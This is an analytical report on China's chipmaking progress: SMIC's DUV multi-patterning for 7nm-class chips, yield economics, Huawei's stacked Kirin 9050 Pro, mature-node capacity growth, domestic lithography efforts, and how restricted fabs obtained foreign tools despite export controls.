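The most detailed public measurements come from SemiAnalysis's own laboratory. STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, cut thin slices through a Kirin 9030 and imaged them with an electron microscope. Their figures for the wiring agree closely with the formula:

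| Layer of the Kirin 9030 | Pitch | Likely method |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest wires (M0) | 32.5nm | Quadruple patterning with spacers |
| Next two layers (M1, M2) | 38nm and 40nm | Double patterning with spacers |
| M4 to M6 | 80–82nm | Near the limit of one exposure |
| M7 to M11 | 128–148nm | Well within one exposure |

Double patterning can't make the 32.5nm layer because it would require a k₁ of 0.23, which is below the physical limit. A fab has to divide the pattern again. With double patterning, the 38nm layer needs a printed half-pitch of 38nm, which is the resolution ASML specifies for the NXT:1980Fi.

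The fins of SMIC's 7nm transistors are about 32nm apart. From that spacing, STEEL Team and colleagues inferred that SMIC printed lines at a pitch of 128nm and then divided the pitch by four. The printed pattern is coarser than the wiring of a 28nm chip, so the small size of the features in this layer comes almost entirely from deposition and etching.

N+3 has 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre by the same team's estimate, compared with 107.7 million for TSMC's N6, which does use EUV. Fine wiring is only one reason for N+3's density. SMIC also uses just two fins per transistor, places electrical contacts directly over the active part of the transistor, and leaves less empty space between neighbouring cells. These techniques save area without finer printing, though some make the transistors weaker or their behaviour harder to predict.

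Density is also a poor measure of how good the chip is. The process Intel used for the processors that went on sale in 2026 is far ahead of N+3 overall, even though N+3's lowest wires are closer together, at 32.5nm against 36nm. Those wires only connect transistors over short distances. In tests that SemiAnalysis collected, an Apple low-power core did 20% more integer work than the Kirin's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5. Part of that gap comes from Huawei's designs and part from the process.

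SMIC has some room to advance beyond N+3. STEEL Team and colleagues sketched a successor, N+4, that could match the density of TSMC's 5nm process. It would need wire pitches of about 36nm for M1 and about 35nm for M2. At those pitches, double patterning requires a k₁ of roughly 0.25, which leaves no margin, so both layers would probably need quadruple patterning. Each change is plausible alone, but together they would make N+4 a harder step than N+3 was.

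### What the extra steps cost

The first drawback is the extra scanner time. The American Enterprise Institute report estimates that Chinese fabs use 1.5 to 2 times as many immersion-scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with its best EUV machines. It bases this on about a dozen of the 80 or more lithography steps in a 7nm chip needing two to four exposures each. Those extra exposures would add only 15 to 45% to the total for all 80 steps, so the estimate makes most sense for immersion scanners alone, since simpler machines can print many of the other layers. The estimate is rough, and a process that relies on spacers may need fewer exposures but more deposition and etching.

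Alignment error also limits which nodes a scanner can make. AnandTech's *ASML Ships Twinscan NXT:2000i Scanner for 7nm and 5nm DUV* reported that the NXT:1980D could meet the requirements for 7nm. For 5nm, ASML's target was an error of at most 2.4nm on the finished wafer, of which the scanner could contribute 1.9nm, and ASML said the NXT:2000i achieved this. This supports treating the two models differently in export controls, but suggests that doing so hinders 5nm production more than 7nm.

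ASML demonstrated an overlay of 1.2nm when it launched the NXT:1980Di, according to Electronic Design. That is better than the machine's published 1.6nm and below the 1.50nm threshold for US country-wide controls. Upgrades can improve a scanner further after delivery.

SemiAnalysis estimated in 2023 that doubling the lithography cost of a 14nm-class process would raise wafer cost by only about 19%. Lower yield can raise the cost per chip much more. If the share of working chips falls from 80% to 20%, each working chip costs four times as much, even if the wafer costs the same.

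The American Enterprise Institute report cites an estimate that SMIC's 5nm process costs 40 to 50% more than TSMC's equivalent, with yields as low as 20%. SMIC does not publish its yields, so outsiders have to infer them. A 20% yield would normally raise the cost of a working chip by much more than half, so the two figures are hard to reconcile unless the 40 to 50% refers to the price of a wafer or someone else is absorbing the loss. Intel's experience makes serious yield problems plausible. Tom's Hardware cites the company's troubled 10nm process as evidence that heavy multi-patterning can be very costly, even for a firm that could buy any tool it wanted.

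### Phone chips and data-centre chips

TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concluded in March that N+3 could make "a production quality smartphone chip" but would not be viable for data-centre AI chips. Data-centre chips are much larger than smartphone chips, so the limits of DUV and the newness of the process would lead to low yields.

A simple model shows how strongly size matters. If defects fall at random and any one of them ruins a die, the yield is:

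yield = e^(−A × D)

A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. The Kirin 9030 measures about 140mm². If half of these dies work, there are about 0.5 defects per square centimetre. A 700mm² die on the same wafer would have five times the area, so its yield would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The 50% is only an illustration. Designers can get more usable dies by including spare circuits, switching off the faulty part of a die, or dividing a large design into several smaller dies.

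Others think China can tolerate the low yields. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, accepts that multi-patterning "dramatically reduces yields" and makes production slower and more costly. It argues that China could still narrow the gap in computing power by making less advanced chips in large numbers and supplying the extra electricity they need. The American Enterprise Institute report says that SMIC has used multi-patterning to produce viable AI chips.

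Some of this disagreement is about what "viable" means. TechInsights expects N+3 to fail commercially for large chips, but accepts that China may continue anyway out of national pride. A state that values domestic AI chips for security can also pay for a process that an ordinary customer would reject. However much the state spends, though, every faulty die uses scanner hours and deposition capacity that China cannot easily replace. TechInsights' judgement concerns only N+3 and does not rule out large chips on the older, better-understood N+2.

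### Newer chips use two layers of 7nm-class silicon

Huawei's next phone processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, appeared in September 2026. Huawei said it had raised transistor density without relying on a finer process, according to TechNode (2026). It did so by stacking two dies.

The video channel Geekerwan had a laboratory cut open a Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro. Bùi reported in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that the upper die does the computing and is made on SMIC's N+3 process, while the lower die holds the cache memory and input/output circuits and is made on N+2. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed the processes. Copper pads join the dies face to face, and about 80,000 vertical connections carry power and signals through the lower die, taking up about 8% of that die's usable area.

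According to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), each die measures about 121mm², and Huawei gives the density as 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up from 155 million in the previous chip. Huawei counts the transistors in both layers but the area of only one, and on that basis, using two layers instead of one raised the density by just over half. Huawei's figures are not comparable with the 113.4 million that SemiAnalysis calculated for a single layer of N+3.

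The efficiency gain may matter more. Huawei's semiconductor chief, He Tingbo, reported that the part of the chip that runs AI programs used 66% less power at the same performance. These are the company's own results, and the complete stack's yield may still be low. Even so, the design shows a way to improve chips when finer printing becomes too difficult. It does not reduce the need for immersion scanners, because each processor now contains about 240mm² of 7nm-class silicon instead of 140mm².

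### What is harder to convert

A whole fab is harder to convert than a single scanner. A 28nm fab makes planar transistors, so its engineers would have to learn to make fins and many other new structures. They can learn faster with help from a company that already makes them. According to STEEL Team and colleagues, SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong at the Chinese government's direction.

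Dry scanners are the most disputed of the tools. SemiAnalysis argued in 2023 that a fab could make the 40nm wiring of a 7nm chip with a dry scanner and quadruple patterning, and that even older scanners using 248nm light could make the 64nm wiring of a 14nm-class chip. The formula allows both, but the calculation covers regular lines. A chip also needs contact holes and cuts, which would take more exposures on a dry scanner than on an immersion scanner. SemiAnalysis accepted that the economics would be worse, and gave no example of a fab that had made 7nm chips this way.

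Dry scanners are still useful in a 7nm fab. The upper wiring of the Kirin 9030, at pitches of 128nm or more, is coarse enough for a dry scanner to print in one exposure. If a fab has been using an immersion scanner for this wiring, a new dry scanner can free it for finer layers.

Tools for 200mm wafers are much less useful for making advanced chips, because an advanced fab's 300mm wafers do not fit in their chambers or on their stages. A Chinese company that fills a fab with 200mm equipment adds capacity for power devices, sensors and older controllers, but it probably could not convert that capacity to 7nm later.

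Many older deposition tools leave more material on top of a raised line than on its sides, which is acceptable for a thick insulating layer but useless for a 20nm spacer. Others work at temperatures that would damage a soft mandrel. A 1nm variation in film thickness causes a 5% error in a 20nm line but barely matters in a layer hundreds of nanometres thick. An advanced fab can still use older chambers for its upper layers, but for the finest layers it needs tools that control film thickness to a fraction of a nanometre across the whole wafer.

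## How fast is China's mature-node capacity growing, and with whose tools?

Chinese foundries account for nearly 70% of the current expansion in mature-node capacity on 300mm wafers, according to DRAMeXchange, a website of the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce. They still buy most of their tools from American, Dutch and Japanese companies. Even if the new fabs make only 28nm chips today, each one adds to China's stock of scanners and deposition tools that could later make chips at smaller nodes.

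### Capacity and output at SMIC

A fab's capacity is the number of wafers its tools can process in a month, and its utilisation is the share of that capacity in use. A foundry can raise its output for a while by filling idle tools, so higher shipments do not always mean it has added capacity.

SMIC's capacity reached 1.117 million 200mm-equivalent wafers a month in the third quarter of 2026, up from 1.097 million in the second, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际2026年第三季度业绩成色如何？* (2026). The increase was 1.9%, or about 9,000 wafers a month in 300mm terms. Shipments rose by 5.7% over the same three months, and utilisation rose from 93.7% to 97.3%, so only about a third of the extra wafers came from new capacity and the rest came from heavier use of existing tools.

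Over a full year, fuller use of existing tools explains much less of the growth in SMIC's shipments. SMIC shipped 2.50 million wafers in the third quarter of 2025, 文 reported, and 21% more a year later. Utilisation was already 95.8% in 2025, so its later rise to 97.3% accounts for less than two percentage points of that growth. New capacity probably explains much of the rest, but shipments are an imperfect measure of output. At the latest utilisation rate, SMIC would have made about 3.26 million wafers in the quarter, some 200,000 more than it sold. Shipments can grow faster than capacity when a company sells a larger share of what it makes. But SMIC has almost no idle tools left, so it can grow much further only by installing more.

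These totals cover far more than 28nm logic. They include SMIC's 7nm-class lines, and much of the recent growth is in power and memory chips. 付 and 王 (2026) wrote in *中芯国际(688981)2026年三季度业绩点评* that SMIC had shifted capacity from phone chips and some consumer chips to specialty memory and BCD, a process that puts power-switching and control circuits on one chip. Industrial and automotive customers provided 19.3% of SMIC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 11.9% a year earlier, while the smartphone share fell from 21.5% to 14.3%.

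SEMI, the chip-equipment industry's trade association, expects the world's installed chipmaking capacity to grow by 5% in both 2026 and 2027, but that total includes memory and advanced logic as well as mature-node chips.

Growth also depends on wafer size. Many power chips still come from 200mm fabs, and TSMC and Samsung have been cutting their 200mm capacity since the second half of 2025. TrendForce (2026) expects global 200mm capacity to keep shrinking through the first half of 2027. SEMI had forecast that it would rise about 14% to a record of more than 7.7 million wafers a month by 2026, according to IBS Electronics' *china’s mature node chip expansion in 2026 market impact risk*.

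The fastest growth is in Chinese 300mm fabs. The research firm Omdia forecasts that China's 300mm mature-node capacity will grow by 26.8% a year between 2024 and 2027, doubling in three years, according to a repost on the social-media site LunarCrush. If SMIC kept growing at its latest quarterly rate, its capacity would increase by less than 8% a year. A single quarter does not refute Omdia's forecast, because fabs add capacity unevenly and SMIC's total includes 200mm lines. But SMIC is the country's largest foundry, and if it continues at that pace, its competitors will have to grow much faster for the forecast to come true.

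The Chinese foundry Nexchip is building a fourth phase at its Hefei site, with capacity for 55,000 300mm wafers a month at 28nm and 40nm, at a reported cost of 35.5 billion yuan. The added capacity equals about 11% of SMIC's total. IBS Electronics, a chip distributor, wrote that Nexchip would install the tools in late 2026 and start production afterwards, so the project will add to tool purchases well before it adds to output.

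### Will China have 47% of the world's capacity in 2027?

An often-quoted forecast has China's share of world mature-node capacity rising from 34% in 2023 to 47% in 2027. TrendForce's 2023 forecast was much lower. It had China's share rising from 29% to 33% over the same years and Taiwan's falling from 49% to 42%, according to TechPowerUp's *China's Share in Mature Process Capacity Predicted to Hit 29% in 2023* (2023).

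The two forecasts differ by five points even for 2023, so they probably cover different sets of fabs. They may differ in how they classify 28nm, or in whether they count a foreign company's fab in China as Chinese. The share also varies by node, and Liang and Li's *China's 28nm foundry capacity to hit 31% by 2027* forecasts a lower share for 28nm alone than either figure for all mature nodes.

Recent growth rates show what each forecast would require. In October 2024 TrendForce expected the major foundries' mature capacity to grow by 6% in 2025, with most of the increase in China, according to Taipei Times (2024). Suppose world capacity grows at that rate every year from 2023 to 2027. If it starts at 100, it ends at about 126, and China's final share is:

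share = (S + 26 × c) / 126

S is China's starting capacity, which equals its percentage share, and c is the fraction of the growth that takes place in China. China would need about 97% of the growth to raise its share from 34% to 47%, but only about 48% to raise it from 29% to 33%.

The figure of nearly 70% for 300mm wafers lies between the two. It would raise China's share to about 41% from the higher starting point, or 37% from the lower one. The cuts at TSMC and Samsung would add to that, since China's share rises when a foreign company closes an old line. On these assumptions, TrendForce's 33% looks too low, and 47% looks too high unless foreign foundries retire capacity quickly.

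### Tool purchases up to 2024

Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five largest toolmakers in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. That was 66% more than in 2022, which implies about $23 billion that year. China's share of the five companies' worldwide revenue rose from about 25% to 39%.

Only part of that money went into mature-node logic. The total also includes maintenance and other services. The toolmakers' largest Chinese customers included the memory makers YMTC and CXMT and several firms on US restricted lists. Chinese state-owned enterprises provided 69% of the five companies' revenue from China in 2024.

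ASML's sales show the increase most clearly, because the committee counted machines as well as money:

| China's share of ASML's lithography sales, by number of machines | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanners | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry scanners | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography machines | 29% | 44% | 59% |

By value, China's share in 2024 was only 36%, because ASML's costly EUV scanners all went to other countries.

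Dutch controls changed which scanners China bought. Between 2023 and 2024, Chinese orders for two newer immersion models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, fell to zero, while orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled. Buyers said many of these orders were for mature-node production, but the number of immersion scanners overstates growth at 28nm if any of them are used for 7nm work, now or later.

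### Purchases in 2025 and 2026

ASML's later results give China's share by revenue, a rougher guide than a count of machines. That share was 24% in the first quarter of 2025 and about 16% in the first half of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). It rose to 23%, or about €2.7 billion, in the third quarter of 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *每天净赚4亿，阿斯麦仍有烦恼* (2026). These figures put China's share for the first nine months of 2026 at about 19%, roughly half the 2024 level.

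That fall in China's share overstates any drop in its purchases. ASML's total revenue in the third quarter was 55% higher than a year earlier, and the company expects to deliver about 65 EUV scanners of its main type in 2026, up from 44 in 2025. China can't buy any of these scanners, so its share would have fallen even if its spending had stayed the same.

The third quarter also shows how uneven the purchases are. ASML's revenue from China rose 109.5% in three months, according to 中财网's *ASML 26Q3业绩爆表 光刻机供不应求扩产再提速* (2026), while its worldwide sales of immersion scanners rose by 17 machines. Some of the 17 probably went to China, but customers in the United States, Taiwan and South Korea were also ordering heavily.

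A shortage of immersion scanners may limit Chinese buyers in the next two years even where the law does not. ASML expected to deliver about as many of these scanners in 2026 as in 2025. It planned to raise its production capacity for them by 30% in 2027 and to expand again in 2028, but its managers said supply would still fall short of demand in both years. A Chinese fab with a Dutch licence would then compete for scanners with TSMC, Samsung and others.

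SEMI expected China to remain the largest market for chipmaking tools of all kinds in 2026. It forecast worldwide spending of $152 billion that year, 24% more than in 2025.

### Chinese deposition, etching and inspection tools

Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 6% in 2020 to 14% in 2023. Their share of the world market rose from 1.3% to 3.2%. The House committee found that most of this growth was outside lithography.

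A new tool goes through several stages before it can replace an import. The toolmaker first builds a prototype to show that the machine can do the job at all. A fab then runs trial wafers on it and compares the results with those from its existing tools. If the trial succeeds, the fab uses the machine for one step in making a real product, and later for more steps. In volume use, the fab needs many copies of the machine to behave alike for months. News reports often call any of these stages a "breakthrough".

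Chinese toolmakers have made the most progress in deposition and etching. Naura sells both kinds of tool, AMEC is best known for plasma etching, and Piotech specialises in deposition. All three sell to working fabs, so their older products are past the trial stage. Their tools best suit the less demanding steps of a 28nm process, such as thick films, where a fab risks little by replacing an imported chamber. Success on those steps does not prove that a tool can make the spacers and contacts of a 7nm chip.

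At least one toolmaker that the House committee classes as Chinese has sold to a customer that could also buy non-Chinese tools. The committee reported that ACM Research, which makes cleaning equipment, had sold tools to a chipmaker with operations in the United States. The chipmaker formally certified the tools for its production line.

Inspection tools are harder to replace than deposition tools because they have to find a few tiny faults among billions of correct features, quickly enough not to hold up production. KLA still leads this market. A fab can do without the best inspection tools at 90nm, but a small particle that may do no damage at that size can ruin a 28nm chip.

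Money is not the main obstacle for China's toolmakers. The Big Fund, the Chinese government's semiconductor investment fund, has raised about $100 billion in three rounds, and the latest round, of at least $48 billion, especially emphasizes chipmaking tools. SiCarrier, a Huawei-backed toolmaker, raised $2.8 billion for a quarter stake in one subsidiary. The committee thought that China's toolmakers might already have as much capital as they could use.

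### Chinese lithography in 2026

Lithography has changed most since late 2025. In October 2025 the House committee described an immersion scanner from Yuliangsheng, a SiCarrier affiliate in Shanghai, as a prototype that SMIC was testing. By July 2026 the state-owned company Aishengna had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's oldest scanner maker, and had started making immersion scanners for sale.

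Aishengna planned to build about five scanners in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. The first five are those DIGITIMES reported to be in fab trials at 28nm. A source told Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that the scanner would need further testing and was still far from matching ASML's.

Analysts at JP Morgan Chase doubted that a few machines meant much. They wrote that high-volume production depends on "yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs". 财新网's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026) reported that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October that Chinese lithography companies had made no significant progress and lacked drive. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the lack of drive is plausible, because a fab that can still buy an NXT:1980i has little reason to risk its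 yield on an unproven machine.

Twenty scanners would be few compared with the hundreds of imported ones in China, but a 28nm fab does not need many. If each 28nm wafer needs ten immersion exposures and a good scanner makes 100,000 exposures a month, one scanner could support 10,000 wafers a month, and Nexchip's new phase would need five or six. If Aishengna's machines worked half as fast, 20 of them could still support 100,000 wafers a month, nearly twice the capacity of that phase. These round numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that whether Chinese scanners matter for mature nodes will depend more on how good they are than on how many there are.

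In June 2026, when ASML had 98.7% of the market, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that China would reach commercial-scale immersion lithography in the mid-2030s, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). The first Chinese machines appeared a month later. Five machines in trials are well short of commercial scale, so they do not disprove the forecast, but they suggest that progress may be faster than it predicted. China's 2015 plan had called for domestic immersion scanners by 2025, so the programme reached trials about a year late. Scanners for finer work may take much longer. The headline of *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) gives 2038 as the date by which China will complete a viable scanner for 7nm.

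In November 2026 SMEE showed new scanners for wafer production and for packaging, and said that the wafer-production models were moving into volume production. More than 90% of their key components came from Chinese suppliers, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). The remaining components could hold the company back. ASML buys its lenses, mirrors and other critical optics from a single German company, Carl Zeiss SMT, and has told investors that it would effectively have to stop doing business without them. The House committee found that Chinese toolmakers lacked optics of that quality.

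| Type of tool | Chinese makers | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deposition and etching | Naura, AMEC, Piotech | Volume use on many mature-node steps |
| Cleaning | ACM Research | Volume use, with at least one customer that has US operations |
| Other wafer-production scanners | SMEE | Moving into volume production, according to the company |
| Immersion scanners | Aishengna, with teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE | First machines in fab trials at 28nm |
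| EUV scanners | A Chinese prototype project | Prototype, years from production |

### Could an all-Chinese fab get past 90nm?

In November 2025, McGuire estimated that a fab with only Chinese tools would probably be limited to 90nm. Such a fab is limited by its least capable essential tool, which in 2025 was the scanner. SMEE's established dry scanner has a resolution of about 90nm. Even excellent Chinese etching tools would not have helped, because the fab could not have printed a fine enough pattern for them to etch.

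The estimate still holds for volume production at the end of 2026. No Chinese immersion scanner has moved beyond trials, and a fab cannot run commercial production on a scanner whose overlay and reliability are still unproven. The estimate is already doubtful for the next few years, because if the trials at 28nm succeed, the limit could move from 90nm to 28nm in one step. Inspection tools might then become the weakest part of the fab.

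A fab also needs materials that it cannot easily replace. Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the photoresist that immersion scanners use, according to James. A fab with only Chinese tools would probably still depend on imported photoresist, which would leave it open to pressure from foreign governments.

Most Chinese fabs can mix Chinese and foreign equipment. A company can keep its ASML scanners, buy Chinese tools for the easier deposition, etching and cleaning steps, and import tools only for the rest. Chinese toolmakers can therefore support growth at 28nm long before they can equip a whole fab at that node.

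### Have export controls slowed the growth?

Existing controls have not visibly slowed the growth of China's capacity at 28nm and above. Chinese purchases from the five largest toolmakers rose by two-thirds in the two years in which the main controls took effect, and SMIC was still adding capacity in late 2026. This is unsurprising because the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote its rules to spare mature-node production.

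The House committee found that China's advanced logic capacity had expanded only a little since the United States put SMIC on the Entity List in 2020 and began country-wide controls in 2022. Over the same period, China's share of older-node production rose. Advanced and older-node fabs both had access to state money and Chinese customers, so the difference in tool restrictions probably explains part of the difference in growth.

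The controls may have sped up mature-node growth. Companies that expected tighter rules had a reason to buy early, and the surge in NXT:1980i orders fits that explanation. A foundry that cannot get the tools for a large 5nm fab may also spend the money on 28nm capacity instead.

The controls could still have a small effect on capacity growth. Fabs need time to install tools and start production, so tools bought in 2023 and 2024 supported much of the capacity that opened in 2025 and 2026. China's share of ASML's revenue has been lower since then, which might lead to slower growth in 2027. The Dutch licence requirement for the NXT:1980i, in force since September 2024, could be one cause of the lower share. Chinese buyers may also have needed fewer new scanners after stocking up, and the recovery in the third quarter of 2026 does not look like a result of steadily tightening controls.

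Subsidies explain part of the growth. The House committee cites an estimate of $73 billion in direct state funding for China's chip industry between 2014 and 2021, in addition to the Big Fund. Private investors had little reason to build in late 2024. At the time, TrendForce expected the major foundries to use only a little over 75% of their mature-node equipment in 2025, with orders visible about three months ahead and continuing pressure on prices. It still expected capacity to grow, mostly in China. A state that wants domestic supply can accept low returns for years. This is harder for a private company, which has to pay for its tools even when they are idle. Depreciation and amortisation make up about 42% of SMIC's cost of sales, even though its tools are now busy.

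By 2026 demand had caught up. Average utilisation of 200mm lines at the ten largest foundries rose from around 80% in 2025 to nearly 90% in 2026. SemiMedia reported that the research firm IDC expected overall mature-node utilisation to stay above 80%. Foundries raised prices by an average of 5% to 15% between the first and second quarters and prepared another round of increases.

AI was one reason. DRAMeXchange reported that AI was increasing the use of power chips made at 55nm and above, silicon interposers at 65nm and 55nm, and FPGAs (chips that customers can reconfigure after manufacture) at 40nm and 28nm. SMIC's managers expected wafer supply to remain tight in 2027, though demand for phone chips and cheaper consumer chips was still weak.

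Demand was strong in China earlier than elsewhere. SMIC was already using 95.8% of its capacity in the third quarter of 2025, well above TrendForce's forecast average for the major foundries. A year later, customers in China provided 90.8% of its revenue, according to Ma, and many of them were replacing foreign chips with domestic ones. Export controls give them a reason to switch, because a company that fears losing its foreign supplier will pay for a local one. Subsidies best explain why Chinese foundries kept building through a weak world market, but demand now gives them a commercial reason to continue.

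## Through which gaps do restricted chipmakers obtain tools?

Restricted Chinese chipmakers obtain most of their known foreign tools lawfully. They buy before the US government adds them to a restricted list, through affiliates not on the list, from Dutch and Japanese companies, or under licences from BIS. They can also buy Chinese tools that contain foreign parts. In one well-documented unlawful case, Applied Materials sent ion implanters to SMIC through South Korea without licences. It agreed in February 2026 to pay a penalty of about $252 million.

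### How the House committee gathered its figures

Most public knowledge of these sales comes from the House Select Committee on the CCP, which opened its inquiry in November 2024 and published its findings in October 2025. It asked ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA for their revenue from Chinese customers in fiscal years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025. It also studied Chinese company records and some licence data. In February 2025, *Select Committee on China Calls Out Lam Research* (2025) criticised Lam for failing to disclose sales information, but the committee later wrote that all five companies had cooperated.

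Outsiders cannot check the sales figures because the committee keeps the underlying documents on file. The committee assumed the companies' numbers were accurate, and their fiscal years end in different months, so the combined totals are approximate.

The committee's term "restricted" covers companies on any of three US lists and those companies' known affiliates. The lists are the BIS Entity List, a Treasury Department list that limits American investment, and a Defense Department list of Chinese military companies. Only the Entity List brings an export licence requirement, so a sale to a "restricted" company may have had a licence or may not have needed one.

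The committee did not look for illegal conduct and did not allege any. Each toolmaker told the committee that it fully complied with export controls or had sufficient procedures to do so.

Five restricted companies were among each toolmaker's 30 largest Chinese customers. They were SMIC's Beijing company, the flash-memory maker YMTC, and three newer chipmakers, SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn. The committee considers these three part of a covert network of fabs working for Huawei.

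### Dutch and Japanese sales to listed companies

In 2024, Chinese companies that were already on a US list bought about $5 billion of equipment from five toolmakers. The three American toolmakers sold them $786 million, Tokyo Electron $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion, and the two non-American companies accounted for 84% of the total. These sales were only 13% of the $38 billion that Chinese customers spent with the five toolmakers that year, so most of the money came from buyers that were not on any list at the time.

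American toolmakers' sales to these companies fell by 56% between 2022 and 2024, while Dutch and Japanese sales more than tripled. A footnote in the House committee's report gives a 16% rise for the American toolmakers. The fall is more plausible, because the committee also found that these sales dropped from 3.4% of the American toolmakers' worldwide revenue to 1.5%. Applied Materials reported its figures on a slightly different basis from the others, which makes the American total less exact.

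Sales to restricted companies tripled partly because sales to China boomed in general. Restricted companies' share of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's Chinese revenue grew by 50%. If sales to them more than tripled, the two toolmakers' total revenue from China must have more than doubled.

Most of these sales are lawful under US rules because those rules exempt tools that Dutch and Japanese companies ship from their home countries. The Dutch and Japanese governments require licences for some tools and restrict some for particular buyers, but unlike the United States, neither has a blanket ban on its companies supplying tools to listed fabs. *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China*, a Reuters report carried by ARY News, also said the toolmakers' Chinese customers had bought the $38 billion of equipment legally.

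Tokyo Electron's sales are better evidence than ASML's that allied companies replaced American ones. Tokyo Electron competes directly with Applied Materials and Lam in deposition, etching and cleaning, so a Chinese fab that could not get an American tool could often order a Japanese one. McGuire describes this as allied companies "backfilling" US controls. ASML's sales were larger, at $2.98 billion, but no American company makes comparable scanners, so few of those sales can have replaced American ones.

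American companies could also use a version of this gap until December 2024. McGuire, who worked on export controls at the White House, testified that foreign subsidiaries of US and allied toolmakers could sell some equipment to listed Chinese fabs without a licence, even when the parent company could not. BIS wrote its foreign direct product rules for chipmaking tools largely in response. McGuire argues that the rules worked because American sales to restricted fabs slowed in the three months after they were issued. But three months is a short period, and BIS added many companies to the Entity List on the day it issued the rules, so the slowdown may have had more than one cause.

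When Reuters asked toolmakers about the committee's findings, Mark Dougherty, president of Tokyo Electron's US unit, said that the industry's sales to China had started to fall in 2025, partly because of new rules. He also said he would welcome more coordination between the American and Japanese governments. ASML and KLA declined to comment, and Applied Materials and Lam did not respond, according to The Sunday Guardian's copy of the Reuters report.

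The committee's own partial figures for early 2025 fit Dougherty's account. ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted companies were lower than in 2024, though still higher than in 2022. ASML also told the committee that using its immersion scanners to make 3nm to 5nm chips would require advanced deposition and etching tools, and that yields would probably be uneconomic. This argument applies to the most advanced chips but not to 7nm chips, which SMIC already makes with such scanners.

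In October 2024, the committee's leaders warned the Dutch and Japanese governments in private letters that joint controls would lose their effect if each update took a year or more. The committee's report quotes these letters but includes no reply from either government.

### Sales made before a company is listed

American toolmakers look much less cautious when the count includes buyers that the US government listed later. The House committee compared 2024 sales on both bases, leaving out Applied Materials because its data did not match the others':

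| Share of worldwide revenue in 2024 | Companies restricted when they bought | Companies restricted by February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lam and KLA | 2% | 20% |
| ASML and Tokyo Electron | 9% | 19% |

By the second measure, the American and non-American companies depended on these customers almost equally. Lam and KLA made most of their sales to these customers before the US government restricted the customers, while ASML and Tokyo Electron sold them substantial amounts both before and after.

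Lam's figures changed the most. The committee gives the share of Lam's Chinese revenue that came from companies already restricted at the time of sale, and the share from all companies restricted by February 2025. Subtracting one from the other gives the share from companies that were restricted later:

| Share of Lam's revenue from China | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Already restricted at the time of sale | 29% | 7% |
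| Restricted later, by February 2025 | 10% | 52% |
| Not restricted by February 2025 | 61% | 41% |

Lam's sales to companies already restricted fell by about $900 million, while its sales to all companies restricted by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The committee compares the $900 million fall with this $2 billion rise, but the second group includes the first, so the comparison understates the growth in sales to companies restricted later. Separating the groups suggests that those sales rose from roughly $0.4 billion to $3.3 billion.

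The committee wrote only that Lam "may have shifted" its sales to substitute buyers. The figures cannot establish that Lam planned to replace its listed customers. A new fab buys most of its tools in its first few years, so a group of new fabs could produce the same pattern without such a plan. Tokyo Electron's sales moved in the same direction, but by only a few percentage points.

Some toolmakers gave the committee a different explanation for the surge in Chinese sales. They said customers elsewhere had cut their spending in 2023, so the companies shipped orders to China that had been waiting since 2021 and 2022. This could explain much of the rise in total sales, but it explains the change in Lam's mix of customers only if the delayed orders came mainly from fabs that BIS had not yet listed.

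These sales were lawful if the seller had the licences that particular tools required and did not know that the fab made advanced-node chips. The weakness is the time BIS takes to identify and list a new company. In December 2022 BIS listed Pengxinwei, a Huawei-linked fab owned by an investment company of the Shenzhen city government. The same company owns SwaySure and Pengxinxu, which BIS did not list until December 2024. By then, fiscal 2024 had ended for four of the five toolmakers.

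### Affiliates and the suspended 50% rule

A listed company can also have an unlisted affiliate buy tools. Under its traditional standard, BIS applies Entity List restrictions to a listed company and its branches, but not to a legally separate subsidiary unless BIS lists the subsidiary too. If SMIC sets up a new company to run a new fab, an American toolmaker can treat that company as unlisted. A sale to it is lawful if no other control applies and the seller has no reason to think the tool will go to a listed company.

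BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule, replaced that standard on 29 September 2025. The agency wrote that the old approach could help listed companies evade controls by creating new companies, and that finding and listing these one at a time took substantial effort. The new rule automatically extended Entity List restrictions to any foreign company owned 50% or more, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed companies.

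Stakes held by listed companies were added together, so a fab was restricted if one listed company owned 30% of it and another owned 20%. If that fab owned half of a second company, the second company was restricted too, even though the two listed owners together had only a 25% economic interest in it. When the owners' entries had different licence terms, the strictest terms applied.

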